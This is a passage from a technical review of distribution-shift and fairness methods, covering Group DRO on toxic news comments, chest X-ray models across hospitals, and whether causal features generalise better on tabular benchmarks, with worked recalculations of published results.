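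Invariant training has also succeeded with natural environments, though with a different method and task. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) continued training language models on 11 kinds of text, such as film subtitles and news, and tested them on 9 others. Each kind of training text has its own output layer. The model averages the predictions of all these layers, but each batch updates only the shared network and the layer for its kind of text. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts missing words better. For DistilBERT, perplexity fell from 26.0 with ordinary training to 20.3 with this method on the familiar kinds of text, and from 31.5 to 30.3 on the new ones.

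Much of the improvement on familiar text seems to come from averaging several output layers. It cannot come from discarding features, which can only raise the lowest achievable loss. Peyrard and colleagues also trained a model that averages the layers but updates all of them with every batch, and it reached 22.3 on familiar text. On new text this model was worse than ordinary training, at 32.8, so the small improvement there seems to depend on updating the layers separately.

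## News comments and medical images by demographic group, without an engineered reversal

In most of the text experiments, researchers decided how strongly a cue would mislead the classifier. Two larger studies kept the proportions found in real data. One uses the archive of news comments that Adragna and colleagues resampled, and the other uses chest X-rays from several hospitals. Both report results by demographic group, but only the X-ray study tests its models on data from places outside the training set.

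### Sixteen groups of comments

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts. One of them, CivilComments-WILDS, contains about 450,000 of the news comments. A majority vote among the raters decides whether a comment counts as toxic and which identities it mentions. Koh and colleagues split the articles at random, with the comments on 60% of them going into the training set, 10% into the validation set and 30% into the test set, which has 133,782 comments.

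The benchmark covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting the comments about each identity into toxic and harmless ones gives 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and many comments belong to no group.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these 16 groups. The split by label matters because a classifier could be equally accurate on comments about two identities yet flag too many harmless comments about one and miss too many toxic comments about the other.

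### How Group DRO works

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains a model for its worst group instead of its average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to group A and 10% to group B. One model has a loss of 0.2 on A and 1.0 on B, and another has 0.35 on A and 0.5 on B. ERM prefers the first model, whose average loss is 0.28 against 0.365. Group DRO prefers the second, because its highest loss is 0.5 and not 1.0.

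During training, Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high current loss. It needs group labels for the training data but not for new examples. Its objective has no term for features, so the method will keep a spurious feature that lowers the highest group loss.

A large network can make Group DRO's objective useless by fitting every training example, because every group then has zero training loss and there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender. ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. When a strong penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting every example, Group DRO scored 86.7% on the worst group and ERM scored 37.8%. Average accuracy was then 93.5% for Group DRO and 95.8% for ERM.

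Group DRO also protects only the groups on its list. In the two-group example, suppose the list omits a small third group whose loss is 0.3 under the first model and 1.2 under the second. Group DRO still selects the second model. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that every set of groups contains at least one group whose omission either leaves ERM as a solution of the Group DRO problem or allows a solution that is worse than ERM for that group.

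### Average and worst-group accuracy

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT with several methods. These are their test accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Method | Groups used in training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 92.2 ± 0.1 | 56.0 ± 3.6 |
| Reweighting | label | 89.8 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO | label | 90.2 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 1.8 |
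| Reweighting | label × Black | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 66.2 ± 1.2 |
| CORAL | label × Black | 88.7 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 1.3 |
| IRM | label × Black | 88.8 ± 0.7 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |
| Group DRO | label × Black | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |

Reweighting here means sampling equally from each group. The "label" rows use two groups, toxic and harmless. The "label × Black" rows split each group by whether the comment mentions Black people. CORAL penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of a network's features.

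Every alternative to ERM lowered average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 9.6 to 14.0 points. Most of that gain required no information about identity. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally raised worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points, because ERM mainly failed by missing toxic comments, which are rare. The best Group DRO model raised it by only 0.8 points more, with a standard error of about 1 point.

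IRM's invariance penalty contributed almost nothing to its good result in the table. IRM and CORAL both sample equally from the four groups, and plain reweighting on the same groups did just as well, so Koh and colleagues credit the sampling. They also selected the smallest penalty weight in their search, which was $\lambda = 1$ for IRM.

The choice of environments probably explains this. Each of the four contains only toxic or only harmless comments, so the probability of toxicity is always 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two. Any feature that occurs in both kinds of comment therefore fails the invariance condition, whether it is an insult or a mention of Black people. CORAL's penalty is even less suitable, since it discourages the network from representing toxic and harmless comments differently. Adragna and colleagues trained IRM on environments that contained both labels, so the WILDS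 result does not contradict theirs.

Later methods have improved worst-group accuracy by a few points. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports a gain of 4 points over the best WILDS baseline of the time, with an average close to ERM's. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compare methods that use BERT. ERM reaches 85.4% on average and 63.7% on the worst group, and Group DRO reaches 81.8% and 70.6%. Park and colleagues' own method penalises a classifier for relying on directions in which comments with the same label differ between identities. It reaches 81.7% on average and 74.0% on the worst group, where it beats plain resampling (82.2% and 73.3%) by less than a point. ERM's average is almost 7 points lower than in WILDS, which suggests a different protocol, so accuracy levels are not comparable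 between the two sets of results.

### Moving errors within one population

Koh and colleagues report 92.2% as ERM's in-distribution accuracy and 56.0% as its out-of-distribution accuracy, defining the shifted test distribution as the worst group alone. But both figures come from the same model on the same test set, and all 16 groups also appear in the training data. The 2.4-point drop in average accuracy under reweighting is therefore not an in-distribution loss in the sense used for the coloured digits.

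The changes in average accuracy combine fewer errors on toxic comments with more errors on harmless ones. About 11% of all comments are toxic, which would be roughly 14,700 in the test set. If reweighting helps the model catch another 15% of these, or about 2,200 comments, it must also make about 5,400 more mistakes on harmless comments for average accuracy to fall by 2.4 points. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to leave a toxic comment online than to remove a harmless one.

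With news comments, the gain and the loss in accuracy both occur immediately, for different comments on the same site. This differs from giving up in-distribution accuracy now for protection against a change that may never happen. The mix of comments is already known, so a break-even agreement rate would not help with the decision.

Such a transfer does not always require a new training method. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, sampling the two labels equally multiplies the odds of toxicity by $0.89/0.11 \approx 8$. The reweighted classifier then flags a comment when its original probability of toxicity exceeds 11% instead of 50%. Lowering the ERM model's threshold to 11% would have the same effect. Koh and colleagues mention that a deployed system could adjust its threshold, but their table doesn't include an ERM model with a lower threshold, so it is unclear how much retraining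 achieved beyond what that adjustment would have.

Majority accuracy does not always fall much either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied Group DRO to two versions of a synthetic dataset. In one, minority accuracy rose from almost zero to about half, but majority accuracy fell. In the other, minority accuracy also improved substantially, and majority accuracy remained high.

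### Chest X-rays from six collections

A change of hospital is a genuine change of environment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained networks mainly on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. They tested them on five others:

| Collection | Location | Images | Share with pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
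| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 0.7% |

The networks had to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), effusion (fluid around the lungs) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), or to recognise X-rays with no finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race. Yang and colleagues compared six training methods:

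- ERM.
- Resampling, which balances the groups.
- Group DRO.
- DANN, which trains a second network to predict the attribute from the features and trains the features to make it fail.
- CDANN, a version of DANN that takes the diagnosis into account.
- A moving average of the network's weights during training, which aims at better generalisation and ignores the attribute.

The six methods Yang and colleagues tested did not include IRM. Among them, DANN comes closest to the idea of dropping a sensitive attribute, but it requires the features to look alike across groups, which is a different condition from IRM's. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six methods, 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds. They also ran smaller tests on skin and eye images.

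The performance measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For the three diseases, that rate was the share of patients with the disease whom the model missed, and for "no finding" it was the share of sick patients whom the model declared healthy.

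On held-out Boston data, ERM models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. A simple classifier could also predict age, race or sex from the models' features, and models whose features allowed better predictions tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age.

Removing demographic information seemed to reduce in-distribution performance only slightly. For cardiomegaly, the share of sick patients that ERM missed was about 20 percentage points higher in one age group than in the other, and some Group DRO and DANN models closed this gap with a similar AUROC. However, AUROC does not capture every drawback. For "no finding", fairer models had lower precision and F1 scores, and the accuracy of their predicted probabilities differed more between groups.

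### What carried over to other hospitals

Models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere. The correlation between ID and OOD AUROC was high for all 16 combinations of task and attribute. Performance could still fall, even though the models' ranking was stable. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% specificity on external data, so they wrongly flagged more healthy patients.

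Fairness carried over much less reliably. For effusion and age, the ID and OOD gaps had a correlation of 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For pneumothorax and sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of condition and demographic attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

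Yang and colleagues then asked how to choose a fair model without data from the hospital where it will be used. They kept only models whose ID AUROC was close to that of the best ERM model, and compared eight selection rules. The benchmark was oracle selection, which picks the model with the smallest gap at the new hospital. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the attribute gave a smaller average OOD gap than choosing the model with the smallest ID gap. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average OOD gap.

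This supports the idea behind invariant training, since a model that cannot recognise a group cannot use a correlation with it. But the evidence is weaker than the published P-values suggest. Yang and colleagues give $10^{-94}$ for the best selection rule and $10^{-117}$ for DANN, but they averaged over only 42 combinations of hospital data, task and attribute. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 values cannot produce an exact P-value below about $10^{-24}$, even if every value in one set is lower than every value in the other. The test most likely compared the 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule. If so, drawing more bootstrap samples would have made the P-values even smaller without adding any patients.

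The 42 combinations are not independent either. Among the external collections, only CheXpert records race, and SIIM has labels only for pneumothorax. CheXpert therefore contributes $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations, SIIM 2, and the other three collections 8 each. All the results on race outside Boston come from one Californian source and could reflect something particular to it.

### Removing a feature can move errors between groups

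Despite DANN's success, there is reason for caution about removing sensitive information wherever possible. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when the other features determine the label exactly. This happens because, when a model has more parameters than training examples, many solutions fit the data, and the extra feature changes which one training selects.

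In their example, three features determine the label $y$ and the spurious feature $s$:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3.$$

There is one training example, with $z = (1, 0, 0)$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Training chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit it. Without $s$, the only way to fit the example is a weight of 2 on $z_1$, so the model predicts $2z_1$. With $s$, it can put a weight of 1 on both $z_1$ and $s$, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

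$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3.$$

The model with $s$ has the right weight for $z_2$ by luck and the wrong sign for $z_3$. Now take two groups of people. In group A only $z_2$ varies, in group B only $z_3$ varies, and both have mean zero and variance 1. The mean squared errors are:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Average, 80% in A | Average, 50% in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With $s$ | 0 | 16 | 3.2 | 8 |
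| Without $s$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Removing $s$ makes the errors equal by raising group A's error and lowering group B's. It raises the average error if more than three quarters of the people belong to group A. Unlike the loss with the coloured digits, this loss is avoidable, because enough varied data would reveal the exact relation without $s$.

Khani and Liang found the same pattern on CelebA. They trained networks on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a celebrity wears lipstick, with and without an additional input that states whether the person wears earrings. The last column, a new calculation, multiplies each change by the group's share:

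| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it | Effect on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 | −1.8 |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 | +0.9 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 | +1.6 |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 | −1.7 |
| All | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 | −1.0 |

Average accuracy fell by one point, although accuracy rose by 25.8 points in one group and fell by 10.9 in another. If all four groups were the same size, removing the input would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%.

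Khani and Liang also removed 17 identity terms from a set of Wikipedia comments and trained a toxicity classifier on 500 of the comments. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments that had contained "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless ones and fell by 40 points for toxic ones. They partly blame the labels, since annotators had marked some comments as toxic merely for calling someone gay. Some comments are also toxic about one identity but harmless about another, and a classifier cannot distinguish these cases without the identity term.

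Using unlabelled data avoided some of the loss. A model with the spurious feature labelled additional examples, and a model without the feature trained on these labels as well as the original ones. On CelebA, this raised average accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2%, but accuracy for people who wear only earrings stayed at 58.7%. The method helped less with the news comments.

### What a per-group table needs

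An average and a worst group are too little to tell who gains and who loses. Koh and colleagues provide much of what is missing for one model, the Group DRO model that used only the toxicity label. The shares of toxic comments and the overall accuracies below are new calculations from their group sizes and accuracies:

| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Accuracy, harmless | Accuracy, toxic | Overall accuracy |
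|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% | 92.6 | 69.2 | 90.4 |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% | 90.0 | 73.7 | 87.8 |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% | 87.4 | 72.0 | 85.1 |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% | 88.4 | 75.1 | 86.4 |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% | 80.7 | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% | 76.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% | 73.4 | 78.8 | 74.9 |
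| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% | 72.2 | 79.6 | 74.5 |

Comments about Christians have the highest overall accuracy of the eight identities, but the toxic ones have the lowest accuracy of all 16 groups. The lowest accuracy would be 74.5% over the eight identities, compared with 69.2% over the 16 groups. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports the lowest accuracy over "8 subpopulations" and compares it with figures from WILDS. If those are the eight identities, part of the paper's smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy may come from using eight groups instead of 16.

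The model wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless comments about Christians and 27.8% of those about Black people. Across the groups in the table, this rate rises almost steadily with the share of comments that are toxic. The model may be using the mention of a group as a cue, but comments about these groups may also be harder to judge. Koh and colleagues warn that equal error rates need not mean equal treatment when groups differ in difficulty. Base rates also affect how often a flag is correct. Of the comments about Black people that the model flags, 57% are toxic, compared with 49% for Christians, despite the much lower false alarm rate for Christians.

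**Group sizes and uncertainty.** ERM's accuracy on toxic comments about other religions was 57.4%. This group has 520 comments, so the standard error from sampling alone is 2.2 points, compared with less than 0.1 for average accuracy over the whole test set. Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If 16 separate groups of this size all had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 66.5%. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by merging small identities and leaving out mental illness, so that every group has at least 500 comments.

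Some groups in the X-ray study are far smaller. About 44 images in the whole VinDr collection (0.7%) show pneumothorax. Only 5.1% of the collection's images are of patients over 80, so if the disease were equally common at all ages, about two of the 44 would come from this group. With two such images, a model's measured miss rate for these patients could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The gap in error rates between groups depends on the classification threshold. Suppose sick patients' scores follow a normal distribution, and women's scores are 0.2 standard deviations lower than men's. At a threshold where the model misses 5% of sick men, it misses 7.4% of sick women, a gap of 2.4 points. At a threshold where it misses 50% of sick men, it misses 57.9% of sick women, a gap of 7.9 points. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score on each dataset. A hospital without labelled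 data could not do this and might see different gaps.

**Separate ID and OOD values.** Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into the gap that was already there and the effect of the move on each group. For women and men, this is

$$\text{OOD gap} = \text{ID gap} + \text{change for women} - \text{change for men}.$$

They apply it to an ERM model trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding and tested in Boston. In California, the model wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than in California, and the gap between them was 3.2 points. These figures are consistent if the ID gap of 0.1 points was also to women's disadvantage. The OOD gap would have been the same if the error rate had stayed constant for women and fallen by 3.1 points for men.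 A table that gives only the ID and OOD gaps therefore doesn't show whether the model became worse for both groups or for neither.

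## Census, health and education tables, where all features win both columns

Features in survey and patient data have names, so researchers can pick the stable ones by hand, using what they know about the subject, instead of leaving the choice to a training penalty. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks. If causal relations are more stable than others, models restricted to causes should lose less accuracy in a new environment and might overtake models that use all features. The restricted models did not clearly do so in any of the 16 tasks.

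### Three lists of features

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark of tables with natural distribution shifts, and the other two come from earlier work by Hardt and Kim. The targets include income, unemployment, voting, high blood pressure, hospital readmission and whether a student solves an exercise on the first attempt. The environments include regions of the United States, schools and types of health insurance.

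Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the features of each task:

- **Causal** features almost certainly influence the target, and the target is unlikely to influence them.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones. They also include features that may influence the target but could be influenced by it in turn, or whose influence is plausible but uncertain.
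- **Anti-causal** features are effects of the target.

The remaining features have no clear causal link to the target. The strict causal lists contain 4 of 23 features for income and 5 of 7,491 for each of two intensive care tasks.

Nastl and Hardt trained models on each list and on all features. They used 12 methods in every task, including boosted trees and neural networks, and 11 more where there were enough training environments. They ran 50 trials of each method with different settings and kept the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, which avoids the oracle selection of the Colored MNIST experiments. For each list, they then compared the methods with the best combinations of ID and OOD test accuracy. This last step uses OOD accuracy, but it does so for every list.

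### Diabetes, with race as the environment

One task is to predict from a US health survey whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes. The environments are the racial groups that respondents chose for themselves. The 25 features fall into these groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added to the arguably causal list | 13 | Body mass index, diet, exercise, current smoking, income |
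| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, health insurance |
| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, so body mass index is only arguably causal. Health insurance counts as anti-causal because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

Nastl and Hardt plot the accuracies for this task but do not list them. They range from roughly 87.2% to 87.8% in distribution and from 82.5% to 83.5% out of distribution, with the all-feature models at the top of both ranges. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives exact accuracies for a plain neural network on the same task, 87.66% in distribution and 83.22% out of distribution. Predicting that nobody has diabetes would score about 87.3% and 82.6%, as calculated below, so the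 network classifies only about 4 more people per 1,000 correctly in distribution and 6 more out of distribution.

The differences are small because most people do not have diabetes. A model given only someone's education, past smoking, sex and marital status will hardly ever put the probability of diabetes above one half, so it predicts no diabetes for nearly everyone. To check that their conclusions did not depend on this imbalance, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, and the findings held.

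### Pareto dominance and the shift gap

One predictor Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as accurate in both columns and more accurate in at least one. The neural network dominated the constant predictor on the diabetes task. On the coloured digits, neither ERM nor IRM dominated the other, because each was more accurate in one column.

Nastl and Hardt also report the shift gap, which is OOD accuracy minus ID accuracy. The gap is usually negative, and a value closer to zero means a smaller drop in accuracy. On the diabetes task, it is −4.4 points for the network and −4.7 for the constant predictor.

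A small gap is no evidence of a good predictor. If a share $p_{\text{ID}}$ of people in the training environments and a share $p_{\text{OOD}}$ in the new one have the majority label, a constant predictor has the gap

$$A_{\text{OOD}} - A_{\text{ID}} = p_{\text{OOD}} - p_{\text{ID}}.$$

A model that always predicts the majority label has learned nothing, yet its accuracy is the same in and out of distribution when that label is equally common in both environments. If the label is more common in the new environment, its accuracy is higher there. Hospital mortality was the only task in which causal features had a clearly better gap between the two accuracies than the full feature set, and the causal model for that task predicted that every patient would survive.

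In Reddy and colleagues' comparison of five methods, V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, averaged 59.7% in distribution and 63.1% out of distribution over eight TableShift tasks. Its accuracy was the lowest of the five in both columns, despite its having the best gap, at +3.3 points.

### All features against causal features

Models with all features had the highest ID and OOD accuracy in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. No causal model did significantly better, but in some tasks the difference may be too small to detect. The phrase "without exception" in the abstract omits this qualification. The error bars are narrow for the larger tables. The income task has 121,154 people in its ID validation set and, by design, about as many in its ID test set, so an accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about ±0.2 points.

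The arguably causal features also beat the strictly causal ones in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. In 7 tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the majority label. Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy out of distribution than models with causal features in 7 tasks, but in 15 tasks their loss was indistinguishable from that of models with arguably causal features.

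Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having more than a handful of features, and much less from adding the ones that are clearly not causes. Reddy and colleagues' averages for boosted trees fit this reading:

| Features | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | −11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | −8.1 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | −8.2 |

The plain neural network was slightly more accurate out of distribution with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). Both figures are averages over five random settings without tuning, so the half-point difference means little.

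Five tasks have anti-causal features, which are effects of the target. Adding them to the causal or arguably causal features raised out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks. Used alone, they did no better than a constant predictor in distribution, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. For unemployment, where the environments are levels of education, one such feature is the number of weeks a person worked in the past year. Losing a job reduces that number at every level of education, so the feature can predict unemployment reliably without being a cause of it.

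Nastl and Hardt also tested whether errors in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed single features from the causal lists and added single features to the arguably causal ones. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets beat the full set out of distribution only in the task about students' exercises, and all of those subsets lacked the same feature, the skill that the exercise tests. Nastl and Hardt note in their appendix that the mix of skills differs strongly between the training schools and the test schools. Dropping this unstable feature did help, but it is one of the most obvious causes in the study.

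They suggest that the general pattern may arise because environments differ mainly in how often each kind of person occurs. The most accurate rule is then the same everywhere, and using every available feature is the best way to approximate it. In their simulations, which agree with the thresholds in the linear regression example, using all features gave the best OOD accuracy unless a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features.

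They also describe a case where a table could mislead badly. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these records would rate asthma patients as low-risk and might recommend treating them at home, without that care. None of the 16 tasks tests a shift caused by using the model itself.

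### IRM and REx on eight tasks

IRM and REx need at least two training environments with enough data, which only eight tasks have: food stamps, income, unemployment, voting, college completion, hospital readmission, hospital mortality, and length of stay in intensive care. Nastl and Hardt trained both methods on all features and searched penalty weights from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. This search includes models close to ERM, unlike the one for the toxicity classifiers.

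Neither IRM nor REx improved on ordinary models trained with arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Their accuracies typically fell between those of these models and those of ordinary models trained with causal features. IRM was indistinguishable from a model trained with hand-picked causal features in three tasks, and REx was in four.

Nastl and Hardt mention two possible explanations for this. The methods may have found the causes without being told, which would be a success, or they may simply predict poorly. We cannot tell which from the accuracies, because the strictly causal models also often predict little more than the majority label.

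### The reply of August 2025

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the hand-made lists do not separate stable features from unstable ones. They re-examined plots in Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the target changes between environments. They chose income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks in which predictors using all features had the largest lead over those using only causal features.

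In the income task, place of birth and race are on the causal list, but their relation to income changes considerably between regions. In the insurance task, the same is true of age and of difficulties with vision or thinking. Many features outside both causal lists have a relation to the target that hardly changes. A model with all features therefore gained stable information, while the "causal" model kept unstable features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the assumptions of causal generalisation fail in these tables, and that the study does not test whether causal predictors generalise better when those assumptions hold.

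They add a simulation in which a causal feature $x$ and other features $\mathbf{r}$ determine the target:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

In training, $s = 1$. The regression on all features does better when $s = 1$ in the test data too, while the regression on $x$ alone does better when $s = -1$. If the features are independent with variance 1, the errors are $(1-s)^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2 + 1$ for all features and $s^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2 + 1$ for $x$ alone. These are equal at $s = 0.5$, so the link has to lose more than half its strength before dropping $\mathbf{r}$ reduces the error. The example is a little odd because $\mathbf{r}$ appears in the equation that generates $y$ and so looks like a cause itself, but it shows that unstable features can do harm whatever their causal status.

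Nastl and Hardt had already conceded much of this. They write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" and that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such tables. They call their lists approximations, admit they probably made some mistakes, and warn that hidden factors may distort the relations. The reply adds useful detail about which features are unstable, but the two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Nastl and Hardt want advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets where the methods work, while Machlanski and colleagues want a better theory of when the methods should work.

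Machlanski and colleagues infer from the unstable features that the labels are wrong or that unrecorded factors interfere. If the plots show each feature separately, there is a third possibility. Suppose education and place of birth both affect income in the same way in every region. If people born abroad are highly educated in one region and poorly educated in another, the relation between place of birth and income still differs between the regions. A model that includes all the causes would not be affected by this difference.

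The reply also does not identify a stable selection of features that beats using all of them. Nastl and Hardt's results with random subsets suggest that one would be hard to find, although 500 subsets are a small sample of the roughly 8 million possible in the income task. Invariant causal prediction, an algorithm that searches for feature sets with a stable relation to the target, found causes in only one of six tasks.

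### A 16-point loss for IRM

Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of using all features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. For food stamps, a state's economic policy could be one. When the distribution of a hidden confounder changes, the relation between the recorded causes and the target changes too, and other features can help by carrying information about the confounder. The slides for their ICLR 2026 paper list average accuracies of 83.67% ID and 80.89% OOD for a plain neural network, against 67.65% and 65.48% for IRM.

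The paper measures how much information the predictions carry about the label. It uses mutual information $I(A;B)$, which is zero when $A$ reveals nothing about $B$. One of its theorems says that under hidden confounding, a model should maximise the information that its features give about the label within each environment, which favours environment-specific rules over a single invariant one. For features $\Phi$, label $Y$ and environment $E$, the proof assumes in one of its two cases that

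$$I(\Phi;E) - I(\Phi;E \mid Y) \le 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \Phi) \ge 0.$$

But these two differences are equal, because both are $I(\Phi;Y) - I(\Phi;Y \mid E)$. The assumptions can hold together only if that quantity is zero, which means the features are as informative about $Y$ in the pooled data as within environments. Hidden confounding does not guarantee this. The other case has the same problem with the signs reversed.

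The paper's measurements of hidden confounding are also doubtful. For seven of the eight datasets, it estimates that the environment adds about 2 units of information about the label once the features are known. These estimates must be wrong, because a yes-or-no label can carry at most 1 bit of information.

The accuracies do not depend on the theorem. Reddy and colleagues tried 100 settings per method and dataset, selected by ID validation accuracy, and then trained with five random seeds:

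| Task | Network, ID | Network, OOD | IRM, ID | IRM, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 65.78 | 61.75 | 50.28 ± 7.35 | 50.85 ± 1.74 |
| Food stamps | 84.74 | 82.00 | 80.91 ± 0.00 | 78.01 ± 0.00 |
| Diabetes | 87.66 | 83.22 | 42.54 ± 36.5 | 43.48 ± 31.9 |
| Income | 82.92 | 81.46 | 67.91 ± 0.00 | 60.20 ± 0.00 |
| Unemployment | 97.27 | 96.04 | 96.61 ± 0.00 | 94.84 ± 0.00 |
| Average | 83.67 | 80.89 | 67.65 | 65.48 |

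On three tasks, IRM's accuracy was the same to two decimal places for every seed. Networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to agree this closely unless they all gave everyone the same label.

The diabetes row looks like the same failure, except that the networks differ in which class they predict for everyone. Suppose that two of the five networks predicted no diabetes for everyone and three predicted diabetes for everyone. If a share $p$ of people do not have diabetes, the mean accuracy is $0.4p + 0.6(1-p)$ and the standard deviation is $(2p-1)\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}$. The ID mean of 42.54% requires $p = 87.3\%$, which gives a standard deviation of 36.5 points. The OOD mean requires $p = 82.6\%$, which gives 31.9 points. Both standard deviations match the published values, and both values of $p$ match the constant predictor's accuracies quoted earlier.

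A heavy IRMv1 penalty is the likely cause, as in the collapse to a constant prediction on the coloured digits. When all predicted probabilities are close to 50%, a tiny deviation in either direction decides the label for the whole population. Selection by ID accuracy would not necessarily reject such a setting, because a run that happens to predict "no diabetes" for everyone scores 87.3%, close to the best score.

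IRM's loss of accuracy on the diabetes task is a training failure, since requiring invariance does not make a model predict diabetes for everyone. This task alone contributes 9.0 of the 16.0 points that IRM lost in distribution and 7.9 of the 15.4 points it lost out of distribution. It may also not be a valid test of IRM. Reddy and colleagues count it among the datasets with several training environments, but Nastl and Hardt, who use the same benchmark's splits, do not. With only one training environment, ERM's solution already satisfies IRM's condition, so requiring invariance would not lower accuracy.

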